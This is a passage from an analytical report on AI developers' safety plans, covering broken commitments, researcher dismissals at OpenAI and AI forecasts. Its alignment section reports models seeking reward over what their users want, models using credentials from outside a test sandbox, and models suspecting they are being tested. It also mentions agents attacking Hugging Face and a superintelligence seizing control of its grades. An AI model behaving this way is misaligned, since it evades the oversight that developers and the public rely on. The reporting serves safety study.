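Karpf is more concerned with who makes the decisions. He believes Amodei's worries are genuine, but expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He also doubts that embedded evaluators could restrain the company. Bank supervisors have power because the government puts them inside the banks and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator paid as much as Anthropic's staff would depend on money from people invested in the company, while one paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in scandal.

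Enron's example suggests that requiring outside evaluation by law isn't enough. American law required Enron to have an outside auditor, but Enron paid the auditor and could replace it. Evaluators would be more independent if a regulator chose them and developers paid for them through a common fund.

This choice has become urgent because the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If each developer picks its own auditor, the rule will create the government pressure that Karpf wants but will not solve the problem seen at Enron.

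Karpf wrote in September, before Amodei proposed a law that would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block training runs, so his claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is harder to defend now. The profit motive is still a good reason for outside checks, though it doesn't show that a company's plan is wrong. Drug companies also profit from what they sell, so regulators examine their evidence before approving a drug.

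### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how much outside checks depend on a company's cooperation. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

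OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons.

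The researchers tell a different story, which Forlini (2026) sets out in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff didn't complete her request to remove it.
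- Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

In the letter, published on 8 October, they also deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to a news site. They write that current staff are afraid to speak up, and they worry that OpenAI will use the case to end METR's work or limit what outside auditors can see.

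OpenAI has given the public too little evidence to judge who is right. A company that holds dangerous secrets has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, and a person can care about safety and still break a reasonable rule. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged violations and decided the outcome. Even if the dismissals were justified, the lack of public evidence and independent review is a problem, because outside evaluators need candid answers from staff, who may say less if they don't know why their colleagues were dismissed. OpenAI could reduce the damage by letting someone independent examine the evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion.

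### The developers' replies

A developer could reasonably answer that detailed plans are worthless when the future is so uncertain. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that the field is changing rapidly and that many uncertainties remain about the solutions. OpenAI lists embracing uncertainty among its safety principles. The AI Futures Project quotes Dwight Eisenhower's line that "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything", but takes it as a reason to plan anyway, much as the American military runs detailed war games over Taiwan without knowing how a war there would unfold.

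Uncertainty is a good reason for not knowing the dates or the technical solution, but it doesn't justify failing to decide who will do what. A hospital can decide in advance who has the authority to close a ward, even though it can't know which virus will cause the next epidemic. Similarly, a developer can decide who would stop the training if a model deceived its staff about something important, and what they would need to see before restarting it, without knowing which model will do this first.

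Developers can also point to constraints they have already accepted. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. OpenAI's framework delayed Astra, and METR reported that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold. So frameworks and evaluators have some effect.

They work less well when a company's leaders disagree with them. The Index's reviewers note that OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews its safeguards. At Google DeepMind, it isn't clear who could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Thresholds rarely include numbers, which leaves more room to argue about whether a model has crossed one. A law could help. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government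 block dangerous models.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reply that restraint by one company achieves little. This argument is harder to answer, and it justifies making a promise to stop conditional on what rivals do, but not leaving the conditions vague.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for slowing or pausing AI development under some circumstances. But the Future of Life Institute found that the proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A company could define all three and still make its pause conditional on its rivals' agreement. If the rivals refused, governments would know exactly what terms they had rejected.

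### A checklist for a credible plan

A fair test should ask only for things a company can do. No company can sign a treaty, and none can solve alignment by promising to. The Future of Life Institute asks for a technical plan that is highly likely to work, clear criteria for halting, and protection against insiders who might use superintelligence to seize power. Developers can't yet meet the first of those standards, but they could state what they would have to demonstrate before building superintelligence. Adding the questions that their own replies raise gives a list of six:

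| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| How will it align superintelligence, or what must it show before building it? | No method yet. It wants limits that loosen as safeguards improve | No method yet. Its policy calls for stronger evidence of safety as models improve | Methods for moderately superhuman AI, which would then help align its successors |
| What would make it stop development? | A Critical rating, until it has specified adequate safeguards | A model that crosses the AI research threshold, if no rival is close | Its framework requires only that the weights be secure enough |
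| What would let it resume? | Safeguards that OpenAI judges adequate | A strong argument that the risk is contained, or the loss of its lead | Better security |
| Can an outsider enforce the stop? | No | No. Evaluators can report problems but can't stop training | No |
| How does it respond to rivals? | It may relax its rules if a rival releases a risky model. It proposes shared limits | It may end its delay if it loses its lead. It proposes a law with waiting periods | It may take rivals' weak safeguards into account. Hassabis proposes a watchdog |
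| What stops its own leaders from misusing superintelligence? | A general aim of spreading power widely | Logs to detect misconduct by staff. It recommends stricter controls, covering the chief executive, for the whole industry | Limits on access to weights, but no specific plan for leaders |

Anthropic has the most complete answers, largely because it has written down what it would do at the AI research threshold and what it wants from a law. OpenAI's rule for stopping is stronger in one respect, since it doesn't depend on having a lead, but OpenAI's option to relax its requirements weakens the rule. Google DeepMind explains its technical methods in the most detail but commits to the least.

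These three companies do have plans, but none has a complete plan for superintelligence, and Google DeepMind openly describes its programme as unfinished. The complaint about binding commitments is the most damaging, because a developer could make one without a scientific breakthrough. It could name a test result that would make it stop, and sign a contract giving an outside evaluator the right to suspend training when a model reached that result. The developer would give up some control over its most valuable product, which may be why none of the three has offered to do this.

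## How earlier plans fared against later events

A contract of that kind would matter less if developers reliably kept their voluntary promises. Some of those promises are now old enough to check, as are two 2023 proposals to slow or supervise the whole field, and two long forecasts by former OpenAI researchers and their colleagues. In the table, "untested" means that the condition never clearly arose or that nobody tried the idea.

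| Plan | Promise, proposal or prediction | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | Stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, and help it | Untested, and absent from OpenAI's 2026 principles |
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months | Untested |
| OpenAI's proposed agency (May 2023) | An international body inspects superintelligence projects | Untested, though some early steps have begun |
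| Superalignment (July 2023) | Solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, using 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Abandoned |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Revised several times, then the unconditional promise was abandoned |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Publish safety frameworks, and don't build models whose risks are intolerable | First part mostly kept, second untested |
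| *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) | AGI by 2027, while open models fall behind | AGI date still open, open models wrong |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | AI rapidly automates AI research during 2027 | Behind schedule in 2025, close to it by late 2026 |

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

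OpenAI has never invoked this clause, although the trigger may not be far off. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, based mainly on evidence from Anthropic. If an OpenAI director took that forecast as a reason to help Anthropic, the board would have to agree that Anthropic was careful enough and would probably build such AI before OpenAI did. The second condition is hard to meet in a close race, and Lifland and Kokotajlo put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months in early 2026.

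Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's April 2026 principles don't mention stepping aside. The principles do acknowledge that OpenAI is a much larger force in the world than it used to be. OpenAI doesn't seem to have given a specific reason for the omission, but it may stem from Altman's wish to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the "ring of power". The Charter clause would instead combine two leading projects into one. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company has not formally withdrawn the promise, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

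### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led it, wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* describes three kinds of work needed to align that first researcher:

- using AI to help people judge answers that are too difficult for them to judge alone
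- automatically searching the model's behaviour and internal workings for problems
- deliberately training misaligned models, to see whether these methods would catch them.

Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

OpenAI also pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This covered only the compute it had secured by July 2023, though many readers took it to mean a fifth of all its compute. If OpenAI had 100 units then and tripled its stock every year, it would have 2,700 by July 2026, and the 20 units it had pledged would be less than 1% of the total.

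OpenAI seems not to have kept even the smaller pledge. People familiar with the team's work said it never received the promised compute, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the ten-month-old team and folded its work into broader research, as Goldman (2024) reported. OpenAI said it wanted to integrate the work more deeply across the company, while Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to products.

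The idea of having AI do much of the alignment research has outlasted the team. Pachocki's automated AI researcher, Google DeepMind's bootstrapping and Plan A all depend on it. But with about seven months left before the original deadline, no developer has a method for aligning superintelligence.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) made the clearest promise to stop. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic said it would pause training or delay release if its ability to build models grew faster than its ability to protect them.

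| Version | What Anthropic said about pausing | Its reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It will pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | First version |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It won't train or release models without adequate safeguards | Fixed tests go out of date, so staff must argue that a model is far enough below each threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same, but it drops a promise to define each new safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
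| 2.2, May 2025 | The same, but ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model add little to the risks at this level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It will delay only in certain cases that depend on its rivals | A careful company that pauses alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace |
| 3.1, April 2026 | It adds that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases | Readers had found the wording unclear |

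The current version keeps the conditional approach.

The timing of the two 2025 changes looks bad. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so it dropped its promise to define the next level about two months before the promise would have mattered. It narrowed the security standard in the same month it had to meet that standard. In Anthropic's defence, a company learns most about its rules when it has to apply them, and version 2.1 also added new thresholds for more advanced abilities. But when a company writes its own rules, outsiders can't easily tell whether it revised them because of what it learned or because the changes were convenient.

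Anthropic did keep important parts of the policy. It built filters that block dangerous biological and chemical material, and found the full set of ASL-3 safeguards affordable. The lapses it has disclosed are small. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and ran others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

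In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for dropping the unconditional pause. One is that nobody could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

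Anthropic also found governments more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and it concluded that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

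Uncertainty about thresholds explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade others. It is a weaker reason to drop the commitment to pause, because a cautious company can treat a doubtful case as dangerous, as Anthropic did when it applied ASL-3. The difficulty of meeting the highest requirements was also foreseeable. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that meeting them might take research breakthroughs, and gave this as its reason for committing to pause. The change was in its view of whether a pause by one company would make the world safer.

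Anthropic's 2023 policy also said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to be dangerous, but the current policy lets Anthropic take the danger from other companies' models into account.

People who had relied on the promise were angry. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was also critical but credited Anthropic with breaking its commitments openly instead of waiting to break them quietly.

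Nine months after giving up the unconditional promise, Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had triggered the delay, and that Anthropic may extend it if security and alignment haven't improved enough by January. The company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not punish Anthropic for waiting, although one morning's trading after such a short delay was announced proves little.

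### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

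The companies mostly kept the promise to publish, though some were late and not every signatory did it.

No company has publicly abandoned a model because of the other promise. The nearest case is probably OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, which ended in a release. The companies chose their own thresholds, so they can move them. The Seoul promise made no exception for competition, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all take their rivals' actions into account. Their current policies make it harder to know when they would judge a model's risks intolerable, though the three companies could say they would still refuse to build such a model.

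### Two proposals from 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed that they use the pause to agree on safety rules that independent experts could audit, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

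No leading developer announced such a pause, and no government imposed one, so there is no direct evidence of what a six-month pause would have achieved. The request for safety rules had more success. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy about six months after the letter, and other companies followed, but each company wrote its own rules and kept training models. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work in 2026, after their models had become far more capable than GPT-4. Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have been too early.

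OpenAI proposed an international agency two months after the letter. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested a gradual route:

1. Companies voluntarily adopt some of the rules that the agency might one day require.
2. Individual countries put those rules into law.
3. An international authority inspects and restricts any project above a set level of capability or compute.

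They also suggested that major governments could set up a single project for many existing ones to join.

By late 2026, the first step was well advanced. The second had begun in California, New York and the EU, whose rules require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, a much weaker requirement than inspection. The third had hardly started. The United States and China had agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, but in September President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

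OpenAI has not disowned the idea, and its November proposal for shared limits resembles the yearly limit on AI progress that it suggested in 2023. Its founders argued then that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. An agency would have some of the same trouble, because it would also have to find hidden projects.

### Situational Awareness

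Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team before he published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected the US government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He wanted AI companies to protect their algorithms and model weights as national secrets so the United States could keep its lead.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades eight claims from the essay *Situational Awareness*. As of mid-2026, it rates three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The writer, who runs a website that tracks these grades, discloses that Claude did much of the research and drafting.

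Aschenbrenner's most accurate predictions were about money. Investment in AI has grown even faster than he expected. The scorecard put AI revenue well behind his rough projection of about $100 billion a year, but that judgement was soon out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that rate by July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

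His clearest mistake was to expect open models to fall far behind. In mid-2026, the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leading American ones and much cheaper. This undermines his advice, because stopping theft achieves only a short delay if anyone can download a similar model a few months later. A commenter objected that the open models were still far behind in the ways that mattered, and that investors clearly believed the leading companies had an advantage worth paying for. The scorecard's author conceded that the margin was not huge, and would reconsider if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

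The scorecard found no demonstration of AI doing research from start to finish without people, but the prediction of AGI by 2027 has become more plausible since it appeared. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI that could replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. The government project has not appeared. Officials have become much more involved, but so far they have supervised private companies instead of taking over the work.

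### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) covers similar topics in much more detail. It aims for accuracy and does not recommend a policy. It has two endings, one in which developers race and another in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later.

| Claim in the scenario | What happened |
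|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The lead was zero to two months |
| The leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's 2025 predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the descriptive predictions held up. For example, AI agents became useful to programmers while personal assistants struggled to attract users. By October 2026, Todd put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which made the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed.

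The group's later corrections did less well. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) pushed back the group's forecast for fully automated coding by about three to five years, partly because the group had become less confident that AI was already speeding up research. Progress was then faster than the group expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo had moved his own median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

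In November, METR's work at Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. METR's estimate is very uncertain and covers only one company. Still, anyone who dismissed the scenario in late 2025 because its authors had moved their dates back would have been misled.

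### What lasted

The companies were best at keeping promises that one team could carry out without slowing everyone else down, such as writing frameworks and building filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company even met one nonbinding goal early. It had aimed, by January 2027, to match outside testers at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters, and it did so in October 2026. Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had met it.

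Promises that would have required a company to give up much of its compute or its place in the race fared worse. OpenAI reportedly never delivered the compute it had promised Superalignment, and Anthropic withdrew its unconditional commitment to pause before ever using it. The slowdown of Astra is an important exception, but it delayed OpenAI by only several weeks, and the older promises could have required far greater sacrifices.

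Competition from rivals is the most common reason for the changes, and it is a real problem. But it was also the reason for making some of the promises. OpenAI wrote its Charter clause because it feared a race, so a race is when the clause should matter. A promise that holds only while there is little competition fails to protect the public when it most needs protection.

People may be better at forecasting technology than at forecasting institutions. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* fit that pattern, since they were closer on AI's abilities and revenue than on how many companies and countries would be near the front of AI development. Anthropic's policy also included a hopeful political forecast, that dangerous capabilities would make the risks obvious and help governments coordinate. Anthropic says this mostly hasn't happened.

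Most capability forecasts were poor, however. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, were even further off than AI experts on AI progress in general. Yet most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. The two scenarios did well partly because they expected much faster progress than almost everyone else, and progress happened to be faster than most people expected.

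These cases are also a biased sample. People still discuss *AI 2027* because much of it came true, while scenarios that failed quickly are mostly forgotten. Scorecards are weighted towards predictions with numbers and dates, so they are less useful for assessing political judgements, which may matter more to a plan. Among companies, the bias works against those that wrote down more promises, since a company that never promised to pause, for example, has no such promise to withdraw. This is partly why Anthropic has more revisions to explain than most of its rivals.

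## What the plans assume about timelines, alignment and cooperation

The eight plans make different assumptions about how soon superintelligence could arrive, how hard it is to align, and who will cooperate with whom. The table lists these assumptions, quoting the plans where their wording is short enough. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Plan or family | Timelines | Alignment | Cooperation |
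|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty halt, by Scher and colleagues | "Timelines to ASI may be short" | "AI developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem" | A halt "must extend to all countries", led by the United States and China |
| Compute caps and tool AI, by Aguirre and ControlAI | Aguirre thinks known techniques could already produce human-level agents. ControlAI wants 20 years to build institutions | Unsolved, and many dangers would remain if it were solved | Governments act at home first, then agree internationally |
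| *Superintelligence Strategy* | No date. The danger point is fully automated AI research | Automated research at full speed would probably end in loss of control | Rivals needn't trust each other, but they must communicate and eventually inspect |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Superintelligence in 2030 without a deal. Its authors have since moved their forecasts earlier | Companies are "not on track to align" AI that could replace their researchers | The United States and China can verify a deal, though its authors give it only a 5–20% chance |
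| Scientists' roadmaps | Left open on purpose, with rules that tighten as AI improves | Needs research breakthroughs | The Singapore Consensus is silent. The others want national rules, then international ones |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher "by March of 2028" | Unsolved, but "automated research could help us solve alignment" | Rival developers will accept shared limits |
| Anthropic, in Amodei's words where quoted | AI may soon be able to improve itself without people | "I believe it is possible to build AI safely" | Democracies coordinate first, then work with China where they can verify compliance |
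| Google DeepMind, by Shah and colleagues | Powerful AI is possible by 2030 | Aligned AI can help to align its successors | Mostly silent. The paper sets "structural risks" aside |

Timelines explain little of the disagreement. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. OpenAI's target in *Research acceleration* (2026) is March 2028, which isn't far from that. But MIRI expects such AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods, whereas OpenAI hopes an automated researcher will help make later systems safe.

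### How much time is left?

The biggest factor in the AI Futures Project's change of forecast in November was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. One way to calculate AI's contribution is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.7, which matches the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI.

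METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. By the same arithmetic, AI's contribution would be between 1.2 and 2.4. Lifland and colleagues also consider an estimate of 1.2 for May, so if the low end is right, AI's contribution may have barely grown since then.

They used several methods to forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI:

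| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Run the group's own model, keeping only the results that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each gain in general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

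The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several methods rely on METR's estimate. Employees may also overrate the help they get from AI. But at least three of the methods leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, so they could be too conservative. The February date is the least stable, and it moves later if the model must also match the lower speed-up in May.

The forecast also changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Twelve weeks later, the group expected AI to replace human researchers in 2027. Negotiating a treaty takes much longer than twelve weeks, which is a good reason to prefer plans whose first steps are useful under either forecast.

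Delay would make a halt harder to enforce even if the new dates are wrong. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which developers need about a third as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability. To keep their halt equally strict, inspectors would have to lower the size at which they start monitoring clusters by the same factor each year. The starting threshold of 16 H100 chips would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. MIRI's treaty would stop much of the research behind this trend once it was in force, but it couldn't undo earlier progress.

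### What OpenAI's agents can do unaided

OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The results also depend heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models.

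OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the figures don't isolate the improvement in AI. If researchers learned to give agents the tasks that agents handle best, agents would succeed more often even if the model hadn't changed. The figures could also understate the improvement, because people tend to give better tools more difficult tasks.

An example shows why these agents still need supervision and why that could change quickly. Suppose a project consists of four tasks, each of which would take a person four to eight hours, and success on one doesn't affect the others. Agents would finish all four unaided about 1.5% of the time at October's rate, up from about 0.03% at March's. A less than threefold rise in the success rate for one task therefore raised the rate for the whole project about fiftyfold.

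The median researcher told OpenAI they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. But OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much as these measures suggest, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. This is a problem for any plan that calls for action only after a test result.

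Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many people remain sceptical.

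### Could institutions slow everything down?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it affects the world. For example, an AI system might design a good drug in an afternoon, but a trial would still have to follow patients for months, and a regulator would have to review the results.

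They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They are cautious partly because of what they call a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and more open-ended ones. For example, a computer can check a proof, but it is harder to check whether a research programme is worth ten years of work.

This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and most businesses, but weaker for AI companies, which are small, rich and eager to use their own products. OpenAI's researchers have doubled their agents' success on some tasks in seven months without waiting for the rest of the economy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need any institution to adopt them either.

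Institutions could delay mass unemployment by decades without delaying loss of control. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about both, Plan A would have governments rebuild supervision of the chip industry much too early. Kapoor and colleagues would instead prioritize reforming institutions and making society better able to withstand AI's harms. This would be useful even on short timelines, though it would not stop a superintelligence.

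### What tests say about alignment

Even people who think alignment is feasible don't consider success certain. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Amodei argues in his latest essay that the right choices could make the risks very small, so his disagreement with MIRI is largely about how much good choices can achieve.

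Some of the newest evidence concerns reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever earns a high score in training, whether or not its developer wanted it. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the behavior that scores well in ordinary training is usually the behavior the developer wanted. For example, a model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is a high score will both write working code.

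In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a way to distinguish reward-seeking from doing what users or developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. The later versions followed the grader more often.

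*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why such traits spread during training. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work on every kind of task. If a developer divides 1,000 training exercises evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is practised in 100 exercises. With 100 kinds, it is practised in only ten. Working out what the grader wants could help in all 1,000 exercises either way. Developers value varied training because it makes models more generally useful, but it could also encourage models to work out what the grader wants.

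The finding is a particular problem for plans that rely on AI to do alignment research. A reward-seeking AI researcher would produce work that its graders liked, and nobody could be sure the work was right. But the finding doesn't show that MIRI is correct. o3 is an old model, and its developers normally add safety training. A system that mostly seeks good grades might also be fairly easy to manage as long as people control the grades, though a superintelligence could get better grades by taking that control from them.

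Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 are more encouraging. When tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The earlier Mythos 5 did so in 39%. Anthropic rated the risk of high-stakes unsafe behaviour as low. The drop suggests that developers can correct a specific fault once they know about it.

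Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in separate tests, an early version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. A model can suspect a test and still behave the same way elsewhere, but testers have very few cases without that suspicion to compare against.

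This weakens a method that Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog. Developers audit a model during training with many techniques. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again, until the model appears aligned.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a faulty model will eventually pass its audits. Suppose each retrained model has the same hidden fault, and each round of audits has a 10% chance of missing it. The chance that a faulty model has passed is 52% after seven rounds and 65% after ten. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that developers should change plans if they keep failing in consistent ways. Developers would do better to set the maximum number of attempts in advance.

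The Effective Altruism Forum post *we need breadth first ai safety plans* points out that Google DeepMind's plan could succeed at a crucial stage if the AI that helps with alignment is itself aligned, or if people could easily spot that it wasn't. But the post counts eight conditions that the whole plan needs. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%.

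None of these results settles the case of superintelligence, because people can still inspect what Mythos 5.2 does and recover from most of its mistakes, and the argument about superintelligence concerns what happens when they can't. Tests of present models are much more informative about the next stage, when developers must decide whether to trust AI of roughly human ability with alignment research. The evidence shows that developers can fix the faults they detect, but that detection is getting harder.

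### Cooperation in autumn 2026

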